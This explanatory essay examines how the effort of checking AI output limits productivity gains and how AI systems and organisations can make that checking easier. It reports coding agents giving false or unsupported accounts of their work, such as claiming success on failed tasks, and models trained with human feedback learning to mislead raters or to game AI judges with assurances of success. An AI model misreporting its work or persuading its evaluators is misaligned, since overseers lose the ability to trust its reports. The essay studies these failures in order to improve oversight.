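If checking and other human work limit what AI can save, the gains should shrink between the first draft and the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for this pattern in data on more than 100,000 developers (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026). They counted commits, the saved steps in which programmers record their work. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits by 40%. The total effect rose to 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer, and to 180% with agents that work alone. But the number of software releases rose by only about 30%.

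When agents work alongside the programmer, the gain shrinks between writing code and releasing it. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, they raised the number of lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links. Their estimate of how easily AI can replace human effort, called the elasticity of substitution, is 0.25, which means that it replaces it poorly. A textbook formula for combining two inputs gives a sense of what this implies. If AI work and human work count equally to begin with, and the elasticity is 0.25, then

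output = ((AI work⁻³ + human work⁻³) ÷ 2)^(−1/3)

If AI work becomes 2.8 times as large and human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%. This example assumes equal weights, but with any weights, output has a limit that only more human work, or less need for it, can raise.

Review is only one of these human links. Others, such as deciding what to build, can also limit output, and a team may release software on a fixed schedule however much code it writes. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the lost gain is due to checking. It also found moderately more new apps in four large app stores, but no increase in overall app use. If people didn't want the new apps, more careful review would not have increased use.

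### Reports, emails and "workslop"

For general office work, the evidence that AI creates extra work comes mostly from surveys, often run by companies with something to sell. The best known was reported in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer et al., 2025), which introduced the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the real work to whoever receives it. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, ran the survey with researchers at Stanford. Of the 1,150 full-time US employees surveyed, 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that each case took them almost two hours to deal with.

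Workday, which sells personnel and finance software, reported in January 2026 that correcting and rewriting AI output took nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. In a survey by GitLab, which sells code review tools, 85% of 1,528 software professionals agreed that AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it, according to IT Brew.

These surveys depend on people's memories and on their guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR's programmers got such guesses badly wrong. Recipients may also call a poor report workslop when a colleague wrote it without AI. Still, the Workday figure is more favourable to AI than it sounds, because if rework uses up 40% of the time saved, 60% is left.

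Experiments on office tasks have found clear gains from using AI. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own fields, such as press releases and delicate emails. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The results were easy to check because few of the tasks depended on facts the writer would have to look up, so a reader could judge most of the work just by reading it.

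*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports a larger experiment, which tested how GPT-4 affected the work of 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. A harder task, designed to be beyond the AI's ability, required them to notice that interview notes changed the meaning of figures in a spreadsheet. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it, so starting from the AI's answer made the task harder to get right.

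Today's models would probably solve that problem. The result still matters because the consultants could also have solved it, and more of them did when they had to work through the material themselves. They had no sign that this task was different from the others.

### One person generates and another checks

The time calculation so far assumes that one person writes the request and checks the result, but in an office these are often two people. Suppose an analyst used to spend 60 minutes writing a report and his manager spent 10 minutes reviewing it. Now he spends 5 minutes having an AI system write it and sends it to her unread. If the draft is hard to check, she spends 35 minutes checking it and, on average, another 30 repairing it.

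| | Analyst | Manager | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He writes the report | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| He sends on the AI's draft | 5 | 65 | 70 |

The analyst now works twelve times as fast, but the manager has six and a half times as much to do, so the total time is the same. Her hour probably costs the firm more than his, so the firm has probably lost money.

Studies can miss this cost if they look only at the person who generates the work. METR's first trial timed the programmers, including the time they spent on corrections after review, but not the colleagues who reviewed their changes. The workers who told METR that they were three times as fast were likewise estimating their own time. The study by He and colleagues could detect the cost to others because it had records for the whole company.

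The analyst also has little reason to check. If he spends 35 minutes checking the report, he loses most of the time he saved, and the manager gets the benefit. She may not know that an AI system wrote the report, in which case she will plan for a ten-minute review and either fall behind or approve it when the time is up. If she instead sends it back for him to check, he has a reason to consider whether the draft saved him any time.

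## How an AI system can hand over work so that it can be checked

A manager might need 20 minutes or 35 to check an AI draft, depending partly on what comes with it. If she receives only the text, she has to work out how the system interpreted her request, what material it used and what it skipped. The system could have included much of this information with the draft, with little extra work.

### What a checkable handoff contains

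A checkable handoff consists of a result and a short note that lets the reviewer test the result without redoing the work. The note needs to cover five things.

| What the note gives | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|
| The task as the system understood it | Notice that it answered a different question |
| The assumptions it made | Overrule a choice she disagrees with |
| The sources it used and those it left out | Look for what is missing |
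| What it tested and what it did not | Skip the checks already done and run the others |
| The parts most likely to be wrong | Decide where to start reading |

Take the manager who asked whether her team had handled complaints faster in February. A poor note would read:

> The analysis is complete. The team resolved complaints faster in February, as the average time to resolution fell from 6.0 days to 4.5. All figures are correct.

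A good note on the same task would read:

> "Faster" here means fewer days from arrival to closing, not a quicker first reply. The figures come from the attached spreadsheet, with complaints grouped by the month they arrived. The average fell from 6.0 days in January to 4.5 in February, but the February figure covers only 80 of 100 complaints. The other 20 are still open after 30 days. Counting them as 30 days each would raise the February average to 9.6, making February slower than January. Both averages match a second calculation, but nobody has checked the spreadsheet's dates against the complaint files. The most doubtful part is the treatment of the 20 open complaints.

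The good note is four times as long as the poor one but still takes less than a minute to read. The poor note would pass a fact-check because its figures are correct, but the manager needs the good note to learn about the omission, which she had no reason to think of.

Ordinary software can produce parts of such a note without relying on the model's judgement. It can count the rows in the spreadsheet and the rows behind the average, and it can log which files an agent opened and which commands it ran. The line "80 of 100 rows used" would be accurate even if the model had not detected that any complaints were open. The assumptions and the doubtful parts have to come from the model's own account, which can cover only the problems it has detected.

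In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recommend something similar for programming. They want every claim of success to specify the version of the work it concerns, the test conditions, the record that supports it, and what remains unverified. One agent in their data tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung at the next attempt. An accurate report would have included the test result and a note that startup in the real program was still unchecked. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is untested whether such notes lead people to better decisions.

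### Work reports that claim too much

A work report is an AI system's own account of what it did, checked and left undone. Yang and colleagues studied the work reports of coding agents in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and their agents.

In one of these conversations, a developer's server kept failing because its database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create them at startup and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program looked for them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after a complaint, and found that the code discarded every command for creating a table because each one began with a comment. The agent had changed the code, as it reported, but had no evidence that the change worked.

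Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports, each from a different randomly chosen session, with the record of the agent's work. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more. An unsupported claim may still turn out to be true, so the 37% may include reports that would not have misled anyone.

They also collected cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. Of the 339 such claims they classified, 69% overstated success. For example, one agent passed 225 tests, sent its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done." Another 13% of the claims misreported something the agent had observed, such as the number of files in a folder, 12% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8% attributed work or evidence to the wrong source, object or version. A few claims fall into more than one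 group. The collection leaves out errors that no developer noticed, and the proportions may be different among those.

An agent's admission is weak evidence on its own. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that treat a request to reconsider as a sign that their first answer was wrong. To an outsider, giving in to a mistaken person looks the same as correcting an error. Yang and colleagues compared each admitted claim with the records and set aside 56 that the records couldn't settle. A reviewer who just asks "Are you sure?" without checking the records may talk the system out of a correct answer.

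Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the developer and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Some very long cases raise the averages to 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude the gaps in which the agent waited for the developer, so they don't count the developer's own reading and testing. But part of the agent's time went into finishing work it had already reported as finished, which somebody would have had to do anyway.

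Other studies have found the same problem at very different rates. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined thousands of test runs in which software could check whether the agent had succeeded. In one benchmark, agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on some kinds of task. The rate was 3% on telecom tasks, where the agent and the user share control, perhaps because a user who takes part can see that something is still broken. In a second benchmark, the rate reached 75.8% among coding agents that assessed their own work and gave an explicit status.

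*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer had to correct or object to what an agent did. Inaccurate reports by the agent were involved in 23% of these episodes. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often, but inaccurate reports made up a growing share of their objections. Because total objections were falling, the growing share doesn't mean that inaccurate reports became more frequent. The growth in share was also not statistically significant when agents in code editors and command-line tools were analysed separately.

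### Software that checks the report

If the system keeps a record of its work, software can check the report against that record before a person reads either. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on the model GPT-6 Astra, that searches the record for support for each claim in a report. They compared the detector with the same model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 reports, and the published percentages imply that 484 of them were false or unsupported claims.

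| What a reviewer reads | Claims to read | False or unsupported claims among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 2,356 | 484 |
| Claims the detector flags | 463 | 421 |
| Claims the simple request flags | 367 | 289 |
| A random selection | 463 | about 95 |

The detector found 87% of the bad claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were bad. With the simple request, those figures were 60% and 79%. A reviewer using the detector's list would check about one claim per report instead of nearly six.

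These results probably make the detector look somewhat better than it is. The same research team wrote the detector's instructions and decided which claims were bad, and Yang and colleagues warn that their judgements may share errors with the detector's. The detector also needs a full record of the agent's actions, which a colleague who pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a memo won't pass on. It checks only claims that the report makes, so it would have found nothing wrong with the poor note on the complaints.

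Other AI judges have done far worse. Advani tried five of them with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 at spotting false claims of success, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the second benchmark they scored 0.54. In the first benchmark the judges relied on confident closing language. Simple detectors that weigh the words in the text scored 0.83 and 0.95. The judges may have done worse than Yang and colleagues' detector partly because they assessed whole runs, while that detector had to find support for one claim at a time.

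### Why training can work against checkability

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to raise its predicted ratings. Raters can reward only what they notice. If they prefer a confident summary to an accurate one that ends with three open questions, training will unintentionally favour confident summaries.

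Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own beliefs, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). The same paper reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which a bias in the preference data changes a model's behaviour.

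The best-known experiment on whether training makes errors harder to detect is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a short program, and people had ten minutes to test it.

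Training barely changed how often the models were right, but raters approved their work more often. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the reading task and from 47% to 70% in another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. Reduced effort doesn't explain the increase, since raters used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs than before. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the tests that raters wrote.

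Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the code. The model that gave the rewards in the reading task was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. The model being trained was given too little of the story to work out the answer in about 87% of cases. When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and rewards no longer rose while accuracy fell. The newer model may account for some of this, because the mismatch did not return when they cut the stories short again.

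Chandna and colleagues rebuilt only one of the three setups and did not repeat the part with human raters. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is in normal training. I think they are right. The faulty setup is still instructive for office work, because a judge who had the argument but not the source rewarded persuasion. A manager who approves a paragraph about complaints without opening the spreadsheet is in a similar position.

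A reviewer's approvals may also be used to train the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this can create a feedback loop. Suppose an agent asks a manager to approve forty plans a day, and by the afternoon she approves anything that reads smoothly. If the developer counts her approvals as successes and trains on them, the next version will produce smoother plans and raise fewer awkward questions. She then has even less reason to stop and think, which makes her approvals even less useful to the developer as evidence that the plans are good.

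Mitchell and colleagues argue that this loop exists but do not measure it. It works only if developers train on approvals without checking them against an independent measure of whether the work was right, and outsiders can't easily tell how often that happens. But it doesn't require any developer to want inattentive users. Chandna and colleagues distinguish between feedback from paid raters and feedback from ordinary users, and they say it is from user feedback that models in real products have already learned to mislead.

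AI judges, like tired people, can reward a model for claiming success. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success. The judge gave it higher scores, but its predictions became no more accurate. Yang and colleagues warn that training against their own detector could likewise teach agents to evade it. They therefore propose scoring the report separately from the work, so that an agent earns no credit for the task by describing it well.

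### Marking doubts and linking to sources

A system can mark the passages it is least sure of, but this helps only if it marks selectively. The detector flagged about one claim in five, and a reviewer who follows its flags reads 1.1 claims for every bad one she finds. If it flagged everything, she would read 4.9 claims for every bad one, as she would without flags, and she would soon learn to ignore them. A general warning in effect flags everything, and most of the marketing professionals overlooked the missing holidays despite such a warning.

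Selective flags may also lead a reviewer to stop reading anything else. The detector caught 421 of the 484 bad claims, so someone who reads only its flags will miss the other 63. She still does better with the flags if she would have found only half of the bad claims (242) without them. But if the flags caught only 40% of the bad claims, she would find at most 194 and would have done better without them. So before a firm shows its staff highlighted passages, it needs to know what share of the errors the highlighting catches, not just whether people like it.

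Heavy hedging can also hide good work. In data from Yang and colleagues, one agent reported adding an explanatory label in seven places on a page, but it had missed one of them, a button on a chart. A useful correction would keep the other six and point out the missed button. Withdrawing the whole claim would also avoid the error, but the developer would then have to find out what the agent had done. A reward for making no false claims would favour withdrawing the whole claim. Yang and colleagues suggest testing models with overstated, accurate and over-hedged reports on the same piece of work.

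Links to sources, which are meant to make checking easier, can raise trust even when nobody opens them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users took the mere presence of citations, like fluent style, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Quoting the relevant passage is more useful than linking to it. In the experiment on document answers described earlier, a few relevant passages helped people judge the answers better than an AI explanation did.

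In one case from the work reports, an agent ran a tool that looks for faults in code, kept only the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied," and reported that everything was clean. That line can appear even when the tool has found faults, and a later check did find one. Yang and colleagues point out that if the agent had printed the line next to its claim, readers could have seen how weak the evidence was. They would still have needed to know the tool well enough to recognize that the line doesn't rule out faults.

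### When the system should ask first

A good note reveals a wrong assumption after the work is done, while a question can prevent it. Asking is worthwhile if

time to answer the question < chance that the assumption is wrong × time to repair the result

If an answer takes the manager two minutes and a wrong assumption would take her 50 minutes to repair, the system should ask whenever the chance of being wrong is above 4%. This threshold is low, but each question has to meet it separately, and it rises when a question interrupts other work, because she then loses more than the two minutes it takes to answer. If she is in a meeting, the work may also have to wait until she comes out.

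The right-hand side can also be larger than it looks, because an error takes time to repair only if somebody discovers it. If the manager would never notice that the average left out open complaints, the wrong assumption does its harm through whatever she does with the wrong answer.

When an assumption is easy to reverse, the system can proceed and state the assumption at the top of the note. In the complaints task, it could give both results, one with the open complaints and one without. Questions are better saved for choices that affect all the later work and that only the person can make, such as whether the shop with the refund error should subtract an April refund from April's sales or from March's.

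Real sessions contain many such gaps. Tang and colleagues found that agents had misread what the developer wanted in 27% of the episodes, and that in 44% of those the developer had left out something important. One developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages or something similar to click through, but the agent built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls. A short question would have settled it. Asking might have prevented the misreading in about one episode in eight, if the agent had noticed that something was missing.

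Asking would not have helped with many of the others. Agents misdiagnosed technical problems most often because they acted before gathering enough information about the project. An agent that can find the answer in the files should look there instead of asking. Developers also get tired of questions. Some in these sessions told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, but the agents kept asking.

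A question also frames the problem. If the system asks the manager whether she wants the mean or the median, she will pick one and feel consulted, but the 20 open complaints still won't come up. An open question, such as what she will use the figure for, takes longer but gives her a chance to mention what the system has missed.

### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) wants models to limit the harm from their mistakes by "expressing uncertainty" and by giving users what they need "to make their own informed decisions". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists headings from an earlier version, including the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

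OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that when an agent's instructions are incomplete, it should "fill in details autonomously while carefully controlling real-world side effects". This is compatible with stating assumptions only if the agent reports which details it filled in. Otherwise the user receives a result that depends on choices she never saw.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude, the company's AI model, to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". It also rejects "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" help, which fits the evidence that flagging doubts is useful only when done selectively. Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals" and promises to be open about the differences, for example in its system cards.

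Studies of coding agents give some idea of how large the difference is. Yang and colleagues found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they drew from the SWE-chat collection. Tang and colleagues report that Claude models produced about 95% of the responses they annotated in that collection, so the result is mostly about Claude, in sessions from around the first months after the constitution appeared. It doesn't show that Claude reports its work less accurately than other models, because the collection contains too few responses from other models to compare. Anthropic has since released newer models.

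OpenAI has begun to measure this kind of difference itself. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well the company's models follow its Model Spec, and describes the Spec as a guide that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems towards.

Users can ask for better handoffs from current models. The manager can add a sentence to her request that tells the system to list its assumptions, count the rows it left out and name what it did not check. The system may not comply, however. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common problem was that the agent broke an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of the episodes.

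## How reviewers and organisations can arrange the checking

A reviewer and her employer can decide what she sees first, how much arrives at once and who else looks at it, even though she can't retrain the AI system. Mitchell and colleagues listed such measures in August 2026. They took most of them from research on automation and human-computer interaction, marked a few as their own ideas, and tested none themselves.

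Each measure addresses a particular difficulty. A break may restore a recruiter's attention, for example, but it won't show her the applicants the AI rejected. The table lists the main options, including some from outside the inventory.

| Difficulty | Measure | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Judge before seeing the AI's answer | Experiment with AI advice |
| Framing | Give a written reason for each acceptance | Experiment with AI suggestions |
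| Framing | Read a sample of what the AI rejected | Proposed |
| Lost context | Answer questions about the AI's plan | Experiment with an unclear result |
| Lost context | Approve risky steps first and review the rest in batches | Proposed |
| Lapses of attention | Plant errors | Laboratory searches |
| Lapses of attention | Take turns between aided and unaided work | Flight simulation |
| Lapses of attention | Track review times and disagreements | Proposed |
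| Loss of skill | Do some work without AI | Indirect evidence |

### Thinking before accepting

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it, but on a quarter of the questions it missed the main source of carbohydrates. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

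When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time. The forcing steps raised this to 27%. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing steps recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all questions, forcing steps made almost no difference (57% correct, compared with 56%). These averages imply that people with forcing steps did about five points worse when the AI was right, though a gap this small could be due to chance. They may have become more sceptical of all suggestions without getting much better at telling good ones from bad. If the AI had been wrong on 2% of questions instead of 25%, the same gains and losses would have lowered overall accuracy. Forcing steps therefore make most sense where the AI is often wrong or its errors have serious consequences.

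The three steps were about equally effective, so the experiment gives no reason to think that judging first works better than waiting half a minute.

Participants found the system more complex with forcing steps. They also liked and trusted it slightly less, but these differences could be due to chance. Among all participants who used AI, those who liked and trusted their version more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. If an employer lets staff choose the review tool they like most, they may pick the one that helps them least in catching the AI's errors.

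Forcing also seemed to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of complete swaps that people who enjoy hard thinking got right rose from 2% to 11%. Among other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

Asking reviewers to write down their reasons looks more promising. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave 129 students eight AI suggestions each for improving a proposal they had just written. Four suggestions were sound and four had deliberate flaws, such as a theory supported by invented references. The students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and a randomly chosen half also had to give a brief reason each time.

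Students who gave reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% in the other group. They accepted the sound ones at least as often (86%, compared with 81%), so they had become more selective as well as more sceptical.

On average, students who gave reasons accepted about one fewer flawed suggestion than those who did not. Excluding students who accepted everything, the median time for the eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. The extra three minutes is a short time to spend to avoid an invented theory.

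But many of the reasons were shallow. One student accepted the invented references because "extra evidence always nice", and about one in six of the students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. Some gave the same reason, "Not really necessary", for rejecting every flawed suggestion.

The students also did this only once, with suggestions that were wrong half the time. A reviewer who has to justify forty mostly correct suggestions a day may soon write the justifications without much thought, or ask an AI system to write them.

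Neither experiment deals fully with framing, because participants still judged options that the AI had chosen. A manager who needs an accountant could go further by spending ten minutes writing her own requirements before she opens the AI's scoring sheet, then checking where the two differ. She has to do a small part of the work herself, and the method fails if her own requirements are poor.

### Reading what the AI rejected

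The corresponding measure for applicants whom nobody sees is to read a random sample of their applications. In the example with 170 rejected applications, six of them from suitable people, a recruiter would have to read 66 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, which is a lot of reading for one vacancy.

Sampling works better for checking the criteria over several vacancies. If she uses the same criteria for four similar vacancies and reads 20 rejections each time, she has the same 95% chance of finding at least one suitable person and can then correct the criteria before the fifth. The correction comes too late for most of the people already rejected.

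She can also check the rejections most likely to be mistakes, such as applicants who failed on a single requirement. She will probably find more of the suitable people this way, but she can't use the result to estimate how many remain among the rejections she didn't check.

### Keeping the context within reach

A reviewer who sees an AI system's plan before the work starts can correct the question before anything depends on it. But people can skim a plan just as they skim a draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested with 214 participants whether questions about the plan would make them read it more critically.

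Each participant reviewed five AI plans together with the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. For example, the plan for tidying up city council minutes lacked an essential step. One group had to say what the AI had assumed in at least one step. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked to proceed.

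People who considered the AI's assumptions judged its work correctly more often than those who considered what might go wrong. But none of the three groups differed significantly from the control group in accuracy or in how often they accepted faulty work, so the results don't fully support the paper's claim that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively.

The paper's results are also inconsistent. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy instead of the highest, and does significantly worse than the control group. The task results are also reversed, with people more accurate on faulty work than on sound work. The model may have been set up by mistake to predict wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case the question about assumptions did help, but the published results aren't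 enough to tell.

Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, but the group that answered both was not significantly more accurate than any other.

In separate interviews with 12 people, seven opened the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. The questions often led them back to it. An office can encourage this more directly by showing the source next to the output, so that reviewers don't have to search for the file before checking a sentence.

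Because participants saw the finished draft along with the plan, the experiment doesn't show how much work an early review would save. A sound plan can also lead to faulty work. In the complaints example, a plan to compare average times to closing would look sound, and the 20 missing complaints would become visible only after the system had selected its rows. If the system stops at that point and shows the counts, the manager can catch the omission, which neither the plan nor the finished paragraph would reveal.

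Mitchell and colleagues warn that too many stops cause approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve one small step after another no longer read what they approve. They propose that agents ask for explicit approval before consequential steps, and otherwise finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. A good place to stop is after a choice that all later work depends on, such as which complaints count.

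Each delivery also has to be small enough to check. A team could send back anything that a reviewer can't finish checking in an hour and ask for it in parts. However, splitting the work can hide how the parts depend on one another, so somebody still has to check the whole. In the shop's program, the invoice function and the refund alert each look right alone, and only someone who sees both can notice that they treat refunds in opposite ways.

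### Planting errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert the image of a gun or knife into the picture of a real bag and then immediately show the screener whether she caught it. Security staff call this threat image projection.

The laboratory evidence favours short periods of practice. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making people less likely to miss rare targets. Most failed, but a brief period with common targets and immediate feedback worked, and people remained more willing to report a target when targets were rare again. The participants were laboratory volunteers, so the experiment supports the principle but doesn't measure how well planted images work in airports.

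An office could set its reviewers a short weekly exercise with several documents, half of them faulty, and give them the answers at the end. The programmers who reviewed code with silent defects also did better after seeing how their earlier programs had actually performed.

Planting errors in real work also lets an employer estimate how many genuine errors a reviewer misses. Suppose 1,000 reports contain 20 genuine errors and the employer adds 20 more. The reviewer finds eight of the planted errors and eight genuine ones. Since she caught 40% of the planted errors, she probably caught about 40% of the genuine ones too, which implies a total of about 20 genuine errors.

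With so few planted errors, this estimate is rough. Her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, so the reports could contain about 13 to 42 genuine errors. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the genuine ones. If an employer plants only spelling mistakes, the test won't measure how well staff find other kinds of error. Someone also has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove the 12 she missed before the reports go out.

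MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, suggests that employers introduce random errors and reward workers for vigilance, but it gives no results for this approach. Rewarding workers for catching planted errors would also encourage them to flag everything, unless false alarms count against them.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the AI and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know they are being timed can also easily distort the figures by leaving a document open without reading it.

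Even an honestly reported disagreement rate can be ambiguous, because a reviewer may disagree with the AI less often when she is tired or when the AI has improved. Planting errors in the AI's output can help distinguish the two causes. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or retraining. Staff are more likely to accept the tests if a bad result leads to a lighter workload instead of a reprimand.

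### Breaks, rotation and second reviewers

Planted errors can also show how much a reviewer can check in a day before her accuracy drops. If she catches 70% of them in her first ten reports and 40% in the next ten, her employer has a good reason to limit her to ten a day. But that limit also restricts output, which the employer may have bought the AI system to increase.

Switching between aided and unaided work may restore attention. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, in which people in a flight simulation monitored an automated engine display while doing other tasks. Those who did the engine task by hand for ten minutes detected more of the automation's failures afterwards.

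A reviewer who has handled the same client for months knows what the client's figures usually look like. Moving her to a different subject might refresh her attention, but her replacement wouldn't have that knowledge. Having her write every fifth report herself could do the same while keeping her on the client.

A second reviewer can find errors that the first missed, but this takes more time and helps only if both actually check. Two signatures can even lead to less checking than one if each person relies on the other, as happened with the invented cases in the California custody dispute. The second reviewer should therefore not see the first one's verdict, and could start from the source material while the first starts from the draft. Mitchell and colleagues add that the person who approves the work should not benefit from its approval. An analyst who needs a report finished by Friday,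 for example, is a poor choice for its final check.

### Regular work without AI

Reviewers can stay in practice by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. If a task takes 60 minutes directly and an average of 40 with an AI draft, a worker who does one task in ten without AI will average 42 minutes, two more than if she always used it. The tasks done without AI also give the firm current figures for how long direct work takes and how many errors it contains, which it can use to judge whether the AI helps.

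It is unclear how often people need to practise. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, experienced doctors who stopped using AI showed no lasting loss of skill, which suggests that unaided work may restore some of it. But the trial didn't test occasional practice, and one task in ten may be too few for someone who has never learned to do the work. People may also skip the practice when a deadline approaches, unless managers allow time for it.

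### When AI checks AI

An AI system used as a second reviewer can check every document at the same speed all day, but it adds less the more its errors overlap with the first system's. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of the errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones.

Zietsman (2026) tested AI reviewers on short Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a leap-year error, and found every bug in all five attempts. It was less reliable when the code broke an industry convention. One function estimated interest rates in a way that bond markets don't use. In all five attempts, Claude raised some other plausible concern and declared the code correct.

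Four AI reviewers then examined five more functions that broke such conventions. None of them ever detected the violation of a medical coding rule that the external cause of an injury can't be the patient's main diagnosis. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude described the swapped figures as the official rule in every attempt, while Google's Gemini found the error every time.

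Claude and OpenAI's Codex come from different companies but missed exactly the same two bugs. Adding Codex to Claude's review would have found nothing new, but adding Gemini would have found one more bug. A firm therefore can't assume that an AI reviewer from another company will catch what the first one missed.

Tests that stated the rules in advance caught every bug, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman had written them to catch those particular bugs. The experiments were also very small, and newer models may have learned more conventions. Even so, no model can learn a shop's private refund rule from public text.

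Giving an AI reviewer the rules that the work should follow can help it find errors. In one of Zietsman's experiments, descriptions in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them, and the experiment had to be repeated. An office can deliberately give the reviewer the same kind of information by attaching the returns policy, the eligibility criteria or the client's instructions.

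The AI reviewer can look for contradictions, broken rules and familiar mistakes. A person still has to supply the rules, decide which of the AI's objections matter and look for omissions. AI reviewers had trouble finding omissions in Litvak's benchmark of planted errors.

### What the law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

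AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates generally count as high-risk. These duties were due to apply to such systems from August 2026, but the EU has postponed the date to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). An assistant that drafts ordinary memos or averages complaint times usually falls outside these rules.

Requiring people to be aware of automation bias offers only modest protection, since they often miss errors despite warnings. The power to override a rejection does little for an applicant if the recruiter never opens the application. Article 14 doesn't specify how many rejections someone should read.

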